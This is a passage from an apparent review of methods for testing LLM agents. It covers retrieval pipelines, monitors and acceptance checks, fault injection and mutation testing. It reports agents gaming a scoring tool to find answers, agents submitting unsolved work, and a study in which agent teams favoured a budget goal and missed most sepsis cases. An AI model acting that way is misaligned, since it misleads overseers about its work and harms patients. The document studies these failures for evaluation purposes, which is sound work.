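The prediction includes a gain of 0.084 from a small reranker called MiniLM, but the delivered result is for Balanced, whose listed configuration uses a larger reranker, mxbai. In a separate comparison, MiniLM raised the score by 0.043 and mxbai by only 0.017. Replacing 0.084 with 0.017 lowers the prediction to 0.125 and reduces the shortfall from 63% to 43%. A more cautious correction subtracts only 0.026, the difference between the two rerankers' gains in that comparison, which leaves a shortfall of 57%.

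Choosing the largest gains also inflates the prediction. Each measured gain includes some chance error, and that error probably raised the largest of the dozen. Levy and colleagues give an interval of 0.058 to 0.084 for the combined gain, which implies a typical chance error of about 0.007. If they measured all 12 features that precisely, selecting the top three would add at most roughly 0.02 to the prediction, a fifth of the missing 0.121. The chance error may be larger, because MiniLM's gain was twice as large in one experiment as in the other, though the two started from different baselines.

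Balanced also contains parts that were not in the prediction. One is an agentic loop, which searches and checks repeatedly. It lowered the retrieval score by 0.015 when it was the only addition to the stock pipeline. In separate tests, removing the reranker, the document openings or the MMR setting lowered Balanced's score by 0.072, 0.055 and 0.029 respectively. Those losses add up to 0.156, more than double the whole gain of 0.071. If overlap alone explained the shortfall, each loss should be small, because the remaining parts would make up for the missing one. It seems more likely that something else in Balanced, possibly one of the parts left out of the prediction, lowers its score.

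A cleaner experiment would test all eight combinations of these three changes on the stock pipeline. Levy and colleagues did something similar for pairs of features in six small experiments with 76 questions each, then retested the two strongest interactions on 96 new questions. The interaction between reranking and MMR was −0.058 both times, but the interaction between reranking and the balance of keyword and semantic search changed from −0.110 to +0.027. None of the six interactions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The combined gain in this study was clearly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, but the evidence for the cause and exact size of the shortfall is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

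### Gains in faithfulness

Levy and colleagues also scored faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support. They used GPT-5.1 to split each answer into claims and check them. The gains from four separate improvements predicted a 28% rise in faithfulness, and the best complete system scored 32% above the same reference, so the gains were nearly additive on this measure.

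This comparison is weaker than the one for retrieval. The best system did not consist of the same four improvements. Choosing the largest gains inflates the predicted figure, and choosing the best of many results also inflates the achieved one. Levy and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

The researchers planned to test whether interactions between pairs of stages explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness. Interactions explained 4% when the researchers treated every answer separately, but 43% when they averaged the answers for each configuration and benchmark, because averaging removes much of the random variation from the total. They concluded that the 20% threshold had not been met.

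They then tested the pair with the strongest interaction, query augmentation and the agentic gate, in all 20 combinations on 43 questions, three times each. The interaction had explained about 20% of the variation in the first analysis but explained only 3.3% in the new experiment, although it was still unlikely to be due to chance. Some combinations differed noticeably from the additive prediction, which sums the separate effects of the two components. Splitting a question into sub-questions scored 5.0 points below that prediction when no gate checked the answer, and 4.7 points above it with a gate that drafts several answers and verifies them.

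### Test collections that are too small

Many retrieval experiments use a few thousand documents, but companies may have hundreds of thousands. Levy and colleagues enlarged their collection in steps while keeping the questions the same. They compared Balanced with Standard, a tuned pipeline that answers without an agentic loop.

| Documents | Standard, NDCG@10 | Balanced, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.510 | 0.504 |
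| 15,000 | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| 25,000 | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.456 | 0.488 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| 200,000 | 0.432 | 0.491 |

At 200,000 documents, Balanced scored 13.7% higher, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The researchers say the ranking reversed, but Standard's small leads at 5,000 and 15,000 documents come from one run each and may be noise. A safer conclusion is that the two pipelines performed almost the same on a small collection but clearly differed on a large one. The repeated runs also used the same added documents, so a different set of 200,000 could give a different gap.

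Testing on a sample of the company's documents can be misleading even if the questions are realistic, because a small set contains few near-misses that the retriever could return by mistake. In its component test, the shop's retriever should search the full set of policies and help pages, including any outdated ones that customers' questions can bring up.

### From retrieval scores to an agent's success

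How much a better retriever helps an agent depends on how the agent searches. Suppose a new retriever finds the right document in 88% of searches, up from 80%. If the agent can search three times and each attempt is independent, the chance of finding the document at least once rises by less than one point, from 99.2% to 99.8%. If a question needs two different documents and the agent searches once for each, the chance of finding both rises by 13 points, from 64% to 77%. Real searches are not independent, because a retriever that fails on a question once will often fail on it again, so repeated searching would help less than the three-search example suggests.

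Levy and colleagues compared retrieval scores with faithfulness across 113 configurations and found almost no correlation (−0.01), although with a sample of this size the true correlation could be as large as about 0.2 in either direction. Seven configurations had strong retrieval but weak faithfulness, and six had weak retrieval but strong faithfulness.

The two scores came from different questions, so they don't show that retrieval scores are useless for predicting success. An answer can also be faithful but incorrect, if it accurately repeats the wrong passage. In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is which part of Florida the guitarist Tom Denney was born in. The search found one passage that named Coral Springs as his birthplace and another that placed Coral Springs in the southeast of the state. An agentic loop then judged each passage separately and discarded the second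 because it didn't mention Denney. The agent replied that Denney was born in Coral Springs, Florida. The remaining passage supports that reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question. Retrieval and faithfulness would both score well here, even though the agent failed the task.

A retrieval score also doesn't measure the effect of changes to the steps after the search. Levy and colleagues tried 17 versions of those steps, mostly variations of the agentic loop, and all 17 had the same NDCG@10 of 0.707. The number of answers that exactly matched the reference ranged from four to eight out of 43. That variation may be due to chance, but the retrieval score would have been the same even if it were real.

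The comparison of Standard and Balanced on complete answers shows that the steps after retrieval can affect faithfulness much more than retrieval does. Standard had a slightly better retrieval score, 0.860 against 0.840, but Balanced was much more faithful, at 0.911 against 0.739. (These retrieval scores are higher than in the table above because the questions and documents were different.) When the researchers kept the retrieved documents and had GPT-5.1 write new answers with one common prompt, the difference in faithfulness almost disappeared, at 0.765 against 0.758. Most of Balanced's advantage therefore came from how it wrote and checked its answers rather than from the documents it found. Despite being more faithful, Balanced matched the reference on slightly fewer questions, 13.2% against 16.3% for Standard, a difference of one or two questions out of 43.

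How much better retrieval improves the answers also depends on the model that writes them. Using the same common prompt, Levy and colleagues compared Balanced with Speed, a minimal pipeline that has a small embedding model and no reranker. With GPT-5.1 writing the answers, Balanced scored 0.200 higher on faithfulness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same documents, it scored only 0.043 higher. GPT-5.1 was the only judge for these results, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of Claude Opus 4.7. Still, the difference is large enough that a team should measure the value of its retrieval pipeline again when it changes the answering model, even if the retriever's own score is unchanged.

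## Experiments that change tools, routing, memory or several parts together

How much a new tool, router or memory store helps depends on the rest of the agent, as with a retriever. Several research groups measured this in 2026.

### Five settings in every combination

Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies (a measure of distance) from images, recognising the DNA regions where genes start, predicting how RNA molecules fold, and answering 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The agent's workspace contained published specialist models, and the agent had to choose one and write code to run it. The experiment varied five settings.

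| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information | Nothing extra; the name of the relevant specialist; how to load and call it; a full recipe for the task |
| Reasoning | None; written at each step and discarded; written and kept |
| Verification | Not mentioned; requested; requested with evidence; no submission without convincing evidence |
| Time budget | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | Small, medium or large version of Qwen3.5 |

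These levels make 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations, and the researchers ran each one five times on every task. On three of the tasks the specialist beats the language model, and there the score is

G = (S − B) / (R − B),

where S is the agent's result, B is the language model's result when it answers alone, and R is the specialist's. An agent that matches the specialist scores 1. To compare settings, the researchers took the gap between the best and worst average score among a setting's levels and divided it by the typical spread between reruns of one configuration.

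| Setting | Gene starts | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification request | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, partly because the top level chosen for it was a complete recipe. Every finished redshift run that had the recipe matched the specialist. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time budget had the largest effect on all three tasks, between 1.6 and 1.9.

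On the astronomy questions, giving the agent more information made it less accurate. The language model alone answered 96.7% correctly and the specialist 67.1%, so the agent should have ignored the specialist. Instead, it used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. The full recipe lowered accuracy further, from about 71% to 62%. A component test would probably have passed both the specialist, which performs as published, and the recipe, which explains how to run it. The language model's 96.7% was measured outside the agent, so this isn't a clean test of removing a tool, but the agent's accuracy was so close to the specialist's that its answers almost certainly came from the specialist.

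### When more time lowers the score

On the redshift task, the effect of giving an agent more time depended on what the agent knew. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Information | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.429 | −0.713 | −0.284 |
| How to load and call the specialist | −0.605 | −0.380 | +0.225 |
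| Full recipe | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0 |

Extra time hurt agents with no added information and helped those that had information on how to call the specialist. The interaction was 0.51 by the formula given earlier. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without the information spends the extra minutes on a wrong approach.

The reversal has limited practical importance because all four of those scores are below zero, so most of the runs behind them failed under either budget. The share of runs that did not clearly beat a trivial guess rose from 89% to 92% without the information and fell from 76% to 66% with it. The interaction between time and information was statistically significant for gene starts (p = 0.002), borderline for redshift and not significant for RNA folding.

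Averaging only the runs that finish can also mislead. A longer budget lets weak runs finish, which lowers the average even if no run got worse. The small model's average G fell by 0.067 when its budget rose from 5 to 20 minutes. Among configurations that finished at least three times under every budget, the average barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. A team comparing a candidate with its baseline can avoid this by counting unfinished runs as failures.

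### Taking a revision apart

Another approach is to start from a revision that works and test its parts separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, studied programs that rewrite an agent's harness, try each version on a set of tasks and keep the ones that do well. They applied four such programs to two coding agents, MiniSWE and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4 as the model. The tasks were 97 customer-service cases at a simulated bank and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and each version attempted every task eight times.

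The researchers then split the changes in each of eight revisions into two groups, A and B, and added each group alone to the original agent. The table gives the share of successful runs for five of the eight revisions. AHE and HyperAgents are two of the rewriting methods.

| Case | Original | A only | B only | Full revision | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
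| Bank, Codex, AHE | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| Bank, MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| Bank, Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 | No estimate |

In both HyperAgents revisions for the bank, group A alone beat the full revision, by 1.8 points for MiniSWE and 0.3 for Codex. Leads that small may be chance. There is better evidence that the full revision gained less than the sum of the two groups' separate gains, since both intervals for the difference exclude zero, though the one for Codex only just does. For MiniSWE, group A replaced a general command line with dedicated banking tools, and group B rewrote the instructions for serving customers. They gained 7.0 and 4.6 points separately but only 5.2 together. For Codex, both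 groups consisted of written guidance, and much of it overlapped, such as the advice to check which products a customer is eligible for. An agent probably gains little from receiving the same advice twice.

On Terminal-Bench 2, two groups of changes each lowered Codex's success slightly, yet the full revision raised it by 2.7 points. Group A told the agent to recreate the software environment that a task's checks need and to rerun any check that failed. Group B installed uv, a program for running Python code, where those checks could find it. Wang and colleagues did not estimate the interaction between the two groups because the full revision also included other changes. The gain may have come from those changes, or from combining A and B, since each could plausibly be of little use without the other.

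All 16 revised agents in the study gained some tasks and lost others. The HyperAgents revision of MiniSWE raised average success on the bank tasks by 5.2 points. It solved 13 tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but never solved ten that the original had solved at least once. Some of these changes are due to chance. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, the task has about an even chance of changing status between two sets of eight attempts, even if the agent is unchanged. But the trajectories show a cause for some of the losses. In one task, a customer wanted a checking account, a savings account and a transfer. The original Codex agent handled all three, but a revised version stopped after opening the checking account, and successes fell from five in eight attempts to none.

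### Asking for a check and supplying one

Developers often add a line to the prompt telling the agent to check its work. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, such lines had the smallest effect on the score and hardly changed what the agent did. The share of runs that compared answers with reference data was 19% with no such line and 22% with the strictest one, and about three-quarters of runs checked only the format.

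The researchers then gave two models a tool that could score the current answer at any time. The share of runs in which the models checked against reference data roughly tripled. Average G rose from 0.822 to 0.923 for the medium Qwen model and from 0.865 to 0.889 for Step-3.7-Flash. The cost per run rose by 40% or more.

This comparison favours the tool, because it scored answers against the true solutions, which no agent has in real use. Wiedmann and colleagues describe it as the strongest possible form of checking and expect real systems to offer something weaker, such as a small set of solved examples. In 4.4% of runs, the agent appeared to use the tool to search for the right answer rather than to check its method, but excluding those runs changed little. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that requests have little effect than that tools have a large one.

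In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from general reminders to the original agents to check their tools and verify their results. Success changed by +0.4 and −1.7 points at the bank, and by 0.0 and −4.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2. One of the AHE revisions also allows a comparison in which neither version could see the answers. Written instructions about testing raised MiniSWE's success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 65.9% to 67.7%, while code that warned the agent when it tried to submit work with failed checks raised it to 69.1%. The 1.4-point difference between the two is small but in the same direction.

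### A check that withholds correct work

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. The obvious remedy is a final acceptance check, and Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured the effect of one. Their agents served simulated customers of an online retailer. After each conversation, the model that had run the agent read up to the last eight messages, without access to the database, and accepted or rejected the result.

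Of 229 retail runs, 137 had ended with a wrong result and 92 with a correct one. The check rejected 83 of the wrong results (61%) and 16 of the correct ones (17%), so the share of runs in which the system accepted a wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. In a small trial with airline customers, the check again rejected 61% of wrong results, but also 7 of 17 correct ones.

The usual whole-system score would not reflect any of this. The check runs after the task is over, so it can't change whether the database is right, and a test that grades only the final database would show no benefit from the check. Testing such a check requires four counts: correct results accepted, correct results rejected, wrong results accepted and wrong results rejected.

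Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Zhang and colleagues compare each version of the agent with a plain one using

net value = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC,

where V is the value of a success, L the loss from accepting a wrong result, ΔP the rise in the success rate, ΔF the fall in the rate of wrongly accepted results, and ΔC the added cost. They averaged over success values of $1, $5 and $20. With a loss of $2, a prewritten plan for each task was worth more than the check, at $1.97 a run against $1.53. With a loss of $200, the check was worth $97 and the plan $35. The formula is generous to the check, because it counts a correct result as a success even if the check withheld it. Charging for the 16 withheld results would take roughly 60 cents off each run, which is a large part of $1.53 and almost nothing next to $97.

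Adding more parts brought no clear benefit. The full version of the agent had the plan, the check, a repair step, memory and rules for using tools. It succeeded in 35.9% of 142 runs, compared with 48.1% of 237 runs for the plan alone, but the mix of runs differed. A fairer comparison matches each version with the plain agent on the same tasks. On tasks that change orders or accounts, the full version avoided about as many wrong acceptances as the check alone but added twelve times as much cost, and its success rate was four points below the plain agent's.

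### Splitting a gain between a rule and a response

A monitor watches a run and intervenes when something looks wrong. It has a rule that determines when to intervene and a response that determines what the agent then receives. If a new monitor raises the success rate, its developers will want to know which of the two to improve. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of experiments on agents' decision-making parts, show how to divide the gain. Let μ(d, r) be the average task result with rule d and response r, and let 0 and 1 mark the old and new versions. Then

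μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the rule with the new response in place, and the second is the effect of the response under the old rule.

Suppose the shop has a monitor that flags suspicious refunds, and it tests a better flagging rule and a more helpful message to the agent. The success rate is 60% with neither change, 61% with the new rule alone, 64% with the new message alone and 72% with both. The formula gives the rule 8 of the 12 points and the message 4. If the shop starts from the new rule alone instead, the rule gets 1 point and the message 11. Both divisions are correct, but they differ because of an interaction: the two changes together add 7 points more than the sum of their separate gains, and those points go to whichever change comes second. When parts interact this strongly, the new rule's contribution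 has no single value.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests a monitor that looks for tool results that arrive in the normal format but can't be right, such as a negative price. The monitor learns regularities from records of normal runs, for instance that a field is always positive or that one amount is always a fixed multiple of another. When a new result breaks one of these regularities, the monitor passes it to the agent with a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent can ignore the note. The researchers ran each of four models on 80 workflows containing planted faults. The monitor raised the number of completed runs from 35 to 90 out of 320, a gain of 17.2 percentage points (interval 11.3 to 23.4).

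The formula can't usefully divide this gain between the rule and the response. The baseline has no monitor and never sends a note, so changing the content of the notes can't affect it, and μ(d₀, r₁) equals μ(d₀, r₀). The formula therefore assigns all 17.2 points to the rule, whatever the real cause.

Tests on 57 other workflows with two models suggest that the response to a warning matters more than its timing. With a warning at every step, the agents completed 30 of 114 runs when the notes omitted the recovery tools and 43 when the notes included them. Another test moved the warnings to different points in the run without changing their number. The agents completed 33 runs with the monitor's own timing and 32 with the altered timing. The interval for that difference was −4.4 to +6.1 percentage points, but by the study's own estimate it could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points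 or more.

Zhang and Chang warn against subtracting the 11.4 points that the list of tools added from the overall 17.2 and crediting the rest to detection, because the two figures come from different workflows and different warning rules. The timing test doesn't isolate the effect of detection either, since the moved warnings stayed in the workflows that the monitor had picked out. Measuring that effect would require comparing the monitor's choice of workflows with a random choice of the same number, which they did not do.

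A team whose tools fail in ways similar to the planted faults has good reason to install the monitor, and to work on the list of recovery tools before working on the detector. But those faults limit how far the result generalizes. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults modelled on real incidents, detection fell to 46% and the monitor made no difference to task completion.

Even accurate warnings can do harm if the agent responds badly to them. Zhang and Chang express the net effect as

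change in success = share of runs that would fail × share of those rescued − share that would succeed × share of those spoiled.

Suppose a monitor turns 20% of failing runs into successes and 10% of successful runs into failures. If the agent fails half its tasks, the monitor raises its success rate by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percentage points. If the agent fails 30%, the monitor lowers its success rate by one point. Upgrading to a better model can therefore make an unchanged monitor harmful. The monitor's effect can also depend on how the system responds to a warning. In RestartSmart, one of the experiments in the review, restarting a coding agent with its edits preserved after a warning of likely failure raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same kind of warning gave 66.8%.

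### Tool selection, routing and memory

Zhang and Chang gathered 348 studies and examined 94 comparisons in detail. Only 33 of the 94 ran the changed agent on complete tasks and measured the outcome, and only 14 of those reported uncertainty for the difference. Nine of the 14 favoured the new part, one favoured the old, one showed the new part was no worse within a set margin, and three were inconclusive. Even in a review of this size, few comparisons could support a release decision. The proportions don't describe the whole field, however, because Zhang and Chang chose some comparisons to check claims in their own drafts.

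Tool selection has the most evidence, with 11 of the 33 complete-task comparisons. Agents with hundreds of tools often use a selector that shows the model a short list of them. HYSET, a selector in the review, put the right tools among its first five suggestions slightly more often than the selector it was compared with (84.8% against 83.1%), and the agent using it completed more tasks (69.7% against 66.9%, according to an LLM judge). For another selector, COLT, one of these measures improved and the other got worse.

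When the list from a third selector, BoR, included the right tool, the model chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five tools. But overall accuracy was 71.7% with BoR and 73.3% with the fixed list. If the agent can be right only when the right tool is on the list, BoR listed it for about 77% of requests (71.7 divided by 93.1) and the fixed list included it for about 84% (73.3 divided by 87.1). BoR made the choice easier partly by leaving out the right tool more often. Jarmak, who reviewed 164 scholarly works on coding agents and related systems, describes the same limit in code search, where no later step can inspect or edit a file that an early step left off the list of candidates. Jarmak also concludes that gains in one part of such systems often fail to improve the final outcome.

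There is much less evidence on routers. Routing accounts for 56 of the 348 studies but only two of the 33 complete-task comparisons, too few for Zhang and Chang to draw a conclusion. The most relevant result may still be Yoon and Kim's small experiment with correction examples for the router. No router experiment discussed here gives a reliable estimate of how much a better router improves results on complete tasks.

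It is also unsafe to test a cheaper model by substituting its reply for the large model's at one step of a recorded conversation and keeping the rest of the recording. The review cites a pilot study, *Replay Gap*, in which few recorded states remained valid after such a switch. The shop would have to let the cheaper model handle whole conversations. It should also compare its router with one that sends the same share of requests to the cheaper model at random. Without that comparison, it could mistake the cheaper model's general competence for good routing.

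*Beneath the Surface* tested a group of memory changes to Codex. They kept the opening instructions intact when the agent shortened a long conversation, and stored its working files and skills in a permanent folder. With these changes, success stayed at 69.9% over 712 runs on Terminal-Bench 2. A new prompt and skill file alone gave 70.2%, and the full revision gave 72.1%. The memory changes may have helped keep the new instructions available in long runs, but the study gives no uncertainty interval for the interaction between the two sets of changes, and tasks whose conversations never needed shortening would dilute any benefit.

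A second memory result from Zhang and Chang's review compares a web-browsing agent that saves skills from earlier tasks with a plain agent that gets more steps. The plain agent succeeded on 50.7% of tasks and used about 72,000 tokens per task. The agent with saved skills succeeded on 47.9% and used 107,000. The reported averages have no confidence interval, so the three-point difference may be due to chance. Still, this is a fair comparison for any memory feature, because a team can nearly always spend the same money on giving the agent more steps.

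### Unsafe teams made of safe agents

Some failures appear only when several agents work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

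Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents in a team used the same model. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program detected.

| Model | Team compared with single agent, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
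| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 |

With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs must have missed more than half of the cases on average, since a fall of 59 points leaves at most 41% caught. This is partly because the goals conflict. A program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 of the 100 patients, so it catches at most half of the cases. The teams had moved towards the business goal, while a single agent with the same model and instructions had not.

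Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. An agent that owns one module may never run the assembled program on patient data, so it doesn't discover that the program sends patients with sepsis home. An agent that does discover this may leave the problem alone because fixing it is outside the agent's assignment. Developers normally want agents to stay within their assignments, so tests of single agents don't reveal the problem.

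The obvious remedies mostly failed. A group chat helped a little with two of the models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not close it either. The reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one coding agent that was allowed to change any file.

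The size of the gap is specific to this task. The researchers chose the task because earlier work had found a gap there, and on another of their tasks Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of its members, or from the same team's record on different work. Suppose the shop splits its support agent into one agent that finds orders, one that issues refunds and one that writes replies. Each could pass its own tests while none checks the customer's identity. Only runs of the complete team, scored for safety as well as task completion, would reveal the problem. The shop would also need to repeat these runs whenever it changed the model. On the sepsis task, moving the same team from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would have increased the gap from about one point to 36.

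## Breaking agents on purpose and replaying recorded failures

Most of the experiments described so far changed an agent in the hope of improving it, so nobody knew in advance what a good test should find. A developer can instead break one part on purpose and see which tests fail. This method, called fault injection, provides the strongest case for component tests.

### How fault injection works

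Software engineers have done this to ordinary programs since the 1970s and call it mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to". Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result from the one it gave on the original. The suite's score is

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that a test could kill.

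The denominator leaves out changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, because no test could detect them.

A tester can also introduce a fault in the middle of an agent's run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester chooses a place (such as calls to one tool), a condition (such as the second call) and a fault, which may be a delay, an error, a corrupted result or a call redirected to the wrong tool. A separate log records when the fault occurred, so the tester knows what the tests should have found. The shop could make its order lookup fail on the second call and check whether the agent reports that it can't find the parcel or invents a delivery date.

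### Seven faults in an ordering agent

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues broke seven parts of their food-ordering agent one at a time, each time replacing one function with a broken version and rerunning the agent's test suite. The suite has 238 cases in 23 groups, and nearly every group tests a single part. All 238 cases passed before the experiment, and 225 of them run on every code change.

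| Fault | Failed cases in the matching group | Fall in that group, points | Fall in the pooled score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic filter never rejects | 4 of 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Intent detection finds nothing | 5 of 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Escalation rule never escalates | 8 of 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Defensive scan allows everything | 12 of 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Customers' wording stays unconverted | 12 of 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 |
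| Requests stay unsplit | 10 of 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 |
| Menu matching finds nothing | 20 of 21 | 95.2 | 26.5 |

Each of the first six faults lowered the pooled score (the share of all cases that passed) by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the corresponding group's score by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault spread much further, lowering scores in nine groups, because many other parts use the results of menu matching.

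The tests were good at locating the faults. The score for the broken part's own test group fell the most in five of the seven experiments and second most in the other two. This is partly by design, since the researchers wrote each group to test that part. It was less predictable that the other groups' scores would hold steady, and none of them changed when the filter or the scan was broken. The researchers repeated the experiments with a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, and 16 new cases. All seven matching groups fell by at least 50 points, and six of the faults affected no other group. The researchers had checked beforehand that each new group's score would drop sharply under its matching fault, so only the result for the other groups is informative.

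An early version of the experiment gave misleading results because the researchers used the same running copy of the agent for every pass through the test suite. Orders placed in one pass were still there in the next, so some order-listing tests failed no matter which part was broken. The researchers discovered this when they ran the unbroken agent twice and its scores changed. Any team testing an agent that stores state should run the same check.

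### What the pooled score measures

The drops in the pooled score are small because the groups are small relative to the whole suite. The broken scan failed 12 of the 238 cases, or 5.0%. Even if all 19 cases in its group had failed, the pooled score would have dropped by only eight points. The same dilution would mask failures in a small group in any large suite.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such small falls could disappear in the variation between runs, but their own suite gives the same result every time. A fall from 100% to 98.3% means that four cases broke, and blocking every change that lowered the pooled score would have stopped all seven faults. The group scores showed where each fault was but weren't needed to detect it.

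Variation is a real problem for live tests, but the researchers did not run the live agent with any of these faults. Task success could have fallen by much more or much less than the pooled score, which is the average of a component suite. Without menu matching, the agent might fail to take almost any order, or the model might find the items another way. An off-topic filter that never rejects anything might not affect customers who only want coffee. The experiment is good evidence that component tests locate a fault quickly and cheaply, but not that whole-system tests would have missed the faults.

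### Parts without tests

A pooled score can also hide a group that has no cases, because an ordinary average ignores it and the total can still be 100%. In the same suite, Zhang and colleagues record such a group as uncovered, not passed. If a change leaves a previously tested group with no cases, the suite treats that as a failure, so nobody can improve the score by deleting tests. Four of the 23 groups were uncovered, including routing and memory.

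The suite did not cover routing, a gap it had correctly listed, so it missed a fault there. The agent must not place an order until the customer confirms it, and a batch of fixes had made this rule too strict. In about half of the rounds during the affected period, the customer confirmed but the agent placed no order. The score from an LLM judge of live conversations barely changed, and the team found the problem only when people read the conversations.

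Zhang and colleagues present this incident as a reason to test each part separately, and one component test of the confirmation rule would have caught it. A whole-system test that placed five orders and checked the database would almost certainly have caught it too, because if half of all confirmed orders fail, the chance that all five go through is about 3%. The weak point was the judge, which apparently did not check whether the order existed.

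### Faults in complete workflows

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) tested deliberately broken versions of complete agents, called mutants. They made 1,084 mutants from ten workflows in which several agents pass a customer or a task between them. In some mutants they removed a handover between agents, and in others they gave an agent a forbidden tool, made a tool return errors or deleted an agent's instructions. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini and took 29,601 runs.

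One workflow is an airline's customer service, with one agent that directs requests, one that answers common questions and one that changes seats. The full suite has 13 prompts for this workflow, one for each agent, permitted tool, handover and forbidden tool call. A smaller suite of five prompts imitates an ordinary test of task success, with one prompt to reach each agent and one to make each agent use a tool. The other two suites imitate a developer's quick checks and a random 10% sample.

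| Suite | Killed, judged by tools and handovers | Killed, judged by forbidden tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Task success | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random sample | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| Full | 100% | 100% |

The full suite is guaranteed to score 100%, because the researchers counted a mutant as killable only if one of the suite's prompts killed it. The task-success suite only imitates a real benchmark. Its prompts come from a diagram of the workflow, and a real benchmark might use more or fewer tools per task.

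Every suite ran the complete workflow, so the differences between them come from the choice of prompts. Complete runs can detect a forbidden tool call if a task leads the agent to make one, but ordinary tasks seldom do. Tasks designed to provoke such calls are worth including even when nobody has deliberately broken the agent. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that prompts written for this purpose succeeded in 23 of 248 cases on the original workflows. The shop should therefore include tasks in which a customer pushes for a refund above $100.

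Detection rates were lowest, at 19% to 28%, for mutants that deleted a restriction. Many of these misses may be harmless, because under the researchers' definition the tool stays uncallable after the deletion. The 40% to 56% detection rate for mutants that actually allowed a forbidden call is more concerning.

Some of the recorded kills may be due to chance. The researchers ran each test three times per mutant and counted a kill if at least two runs differed from the original agent's usual behaviour. An unchanged agent that departed from its usual behaviour in 30% of runs would do so in at least two of three runs about 22% of the time, which would count as a kill in the mutation score. To save money, the researchers also ran each mutant only on prompts connected with the changed part, so they could not find side effects elsewhere, like the suspected effect of the chef row on scores for unrelated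 jobs.

### Faults that an agent may never discover

The same fault can test different abilities in different runs, because the agent chooses what to look at next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false tool results into 1,191 runs with simulated retail and airline customers. In one set of tasks, the agent asked a tool to change a flight, and the tool reported success without changing anything. The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation.

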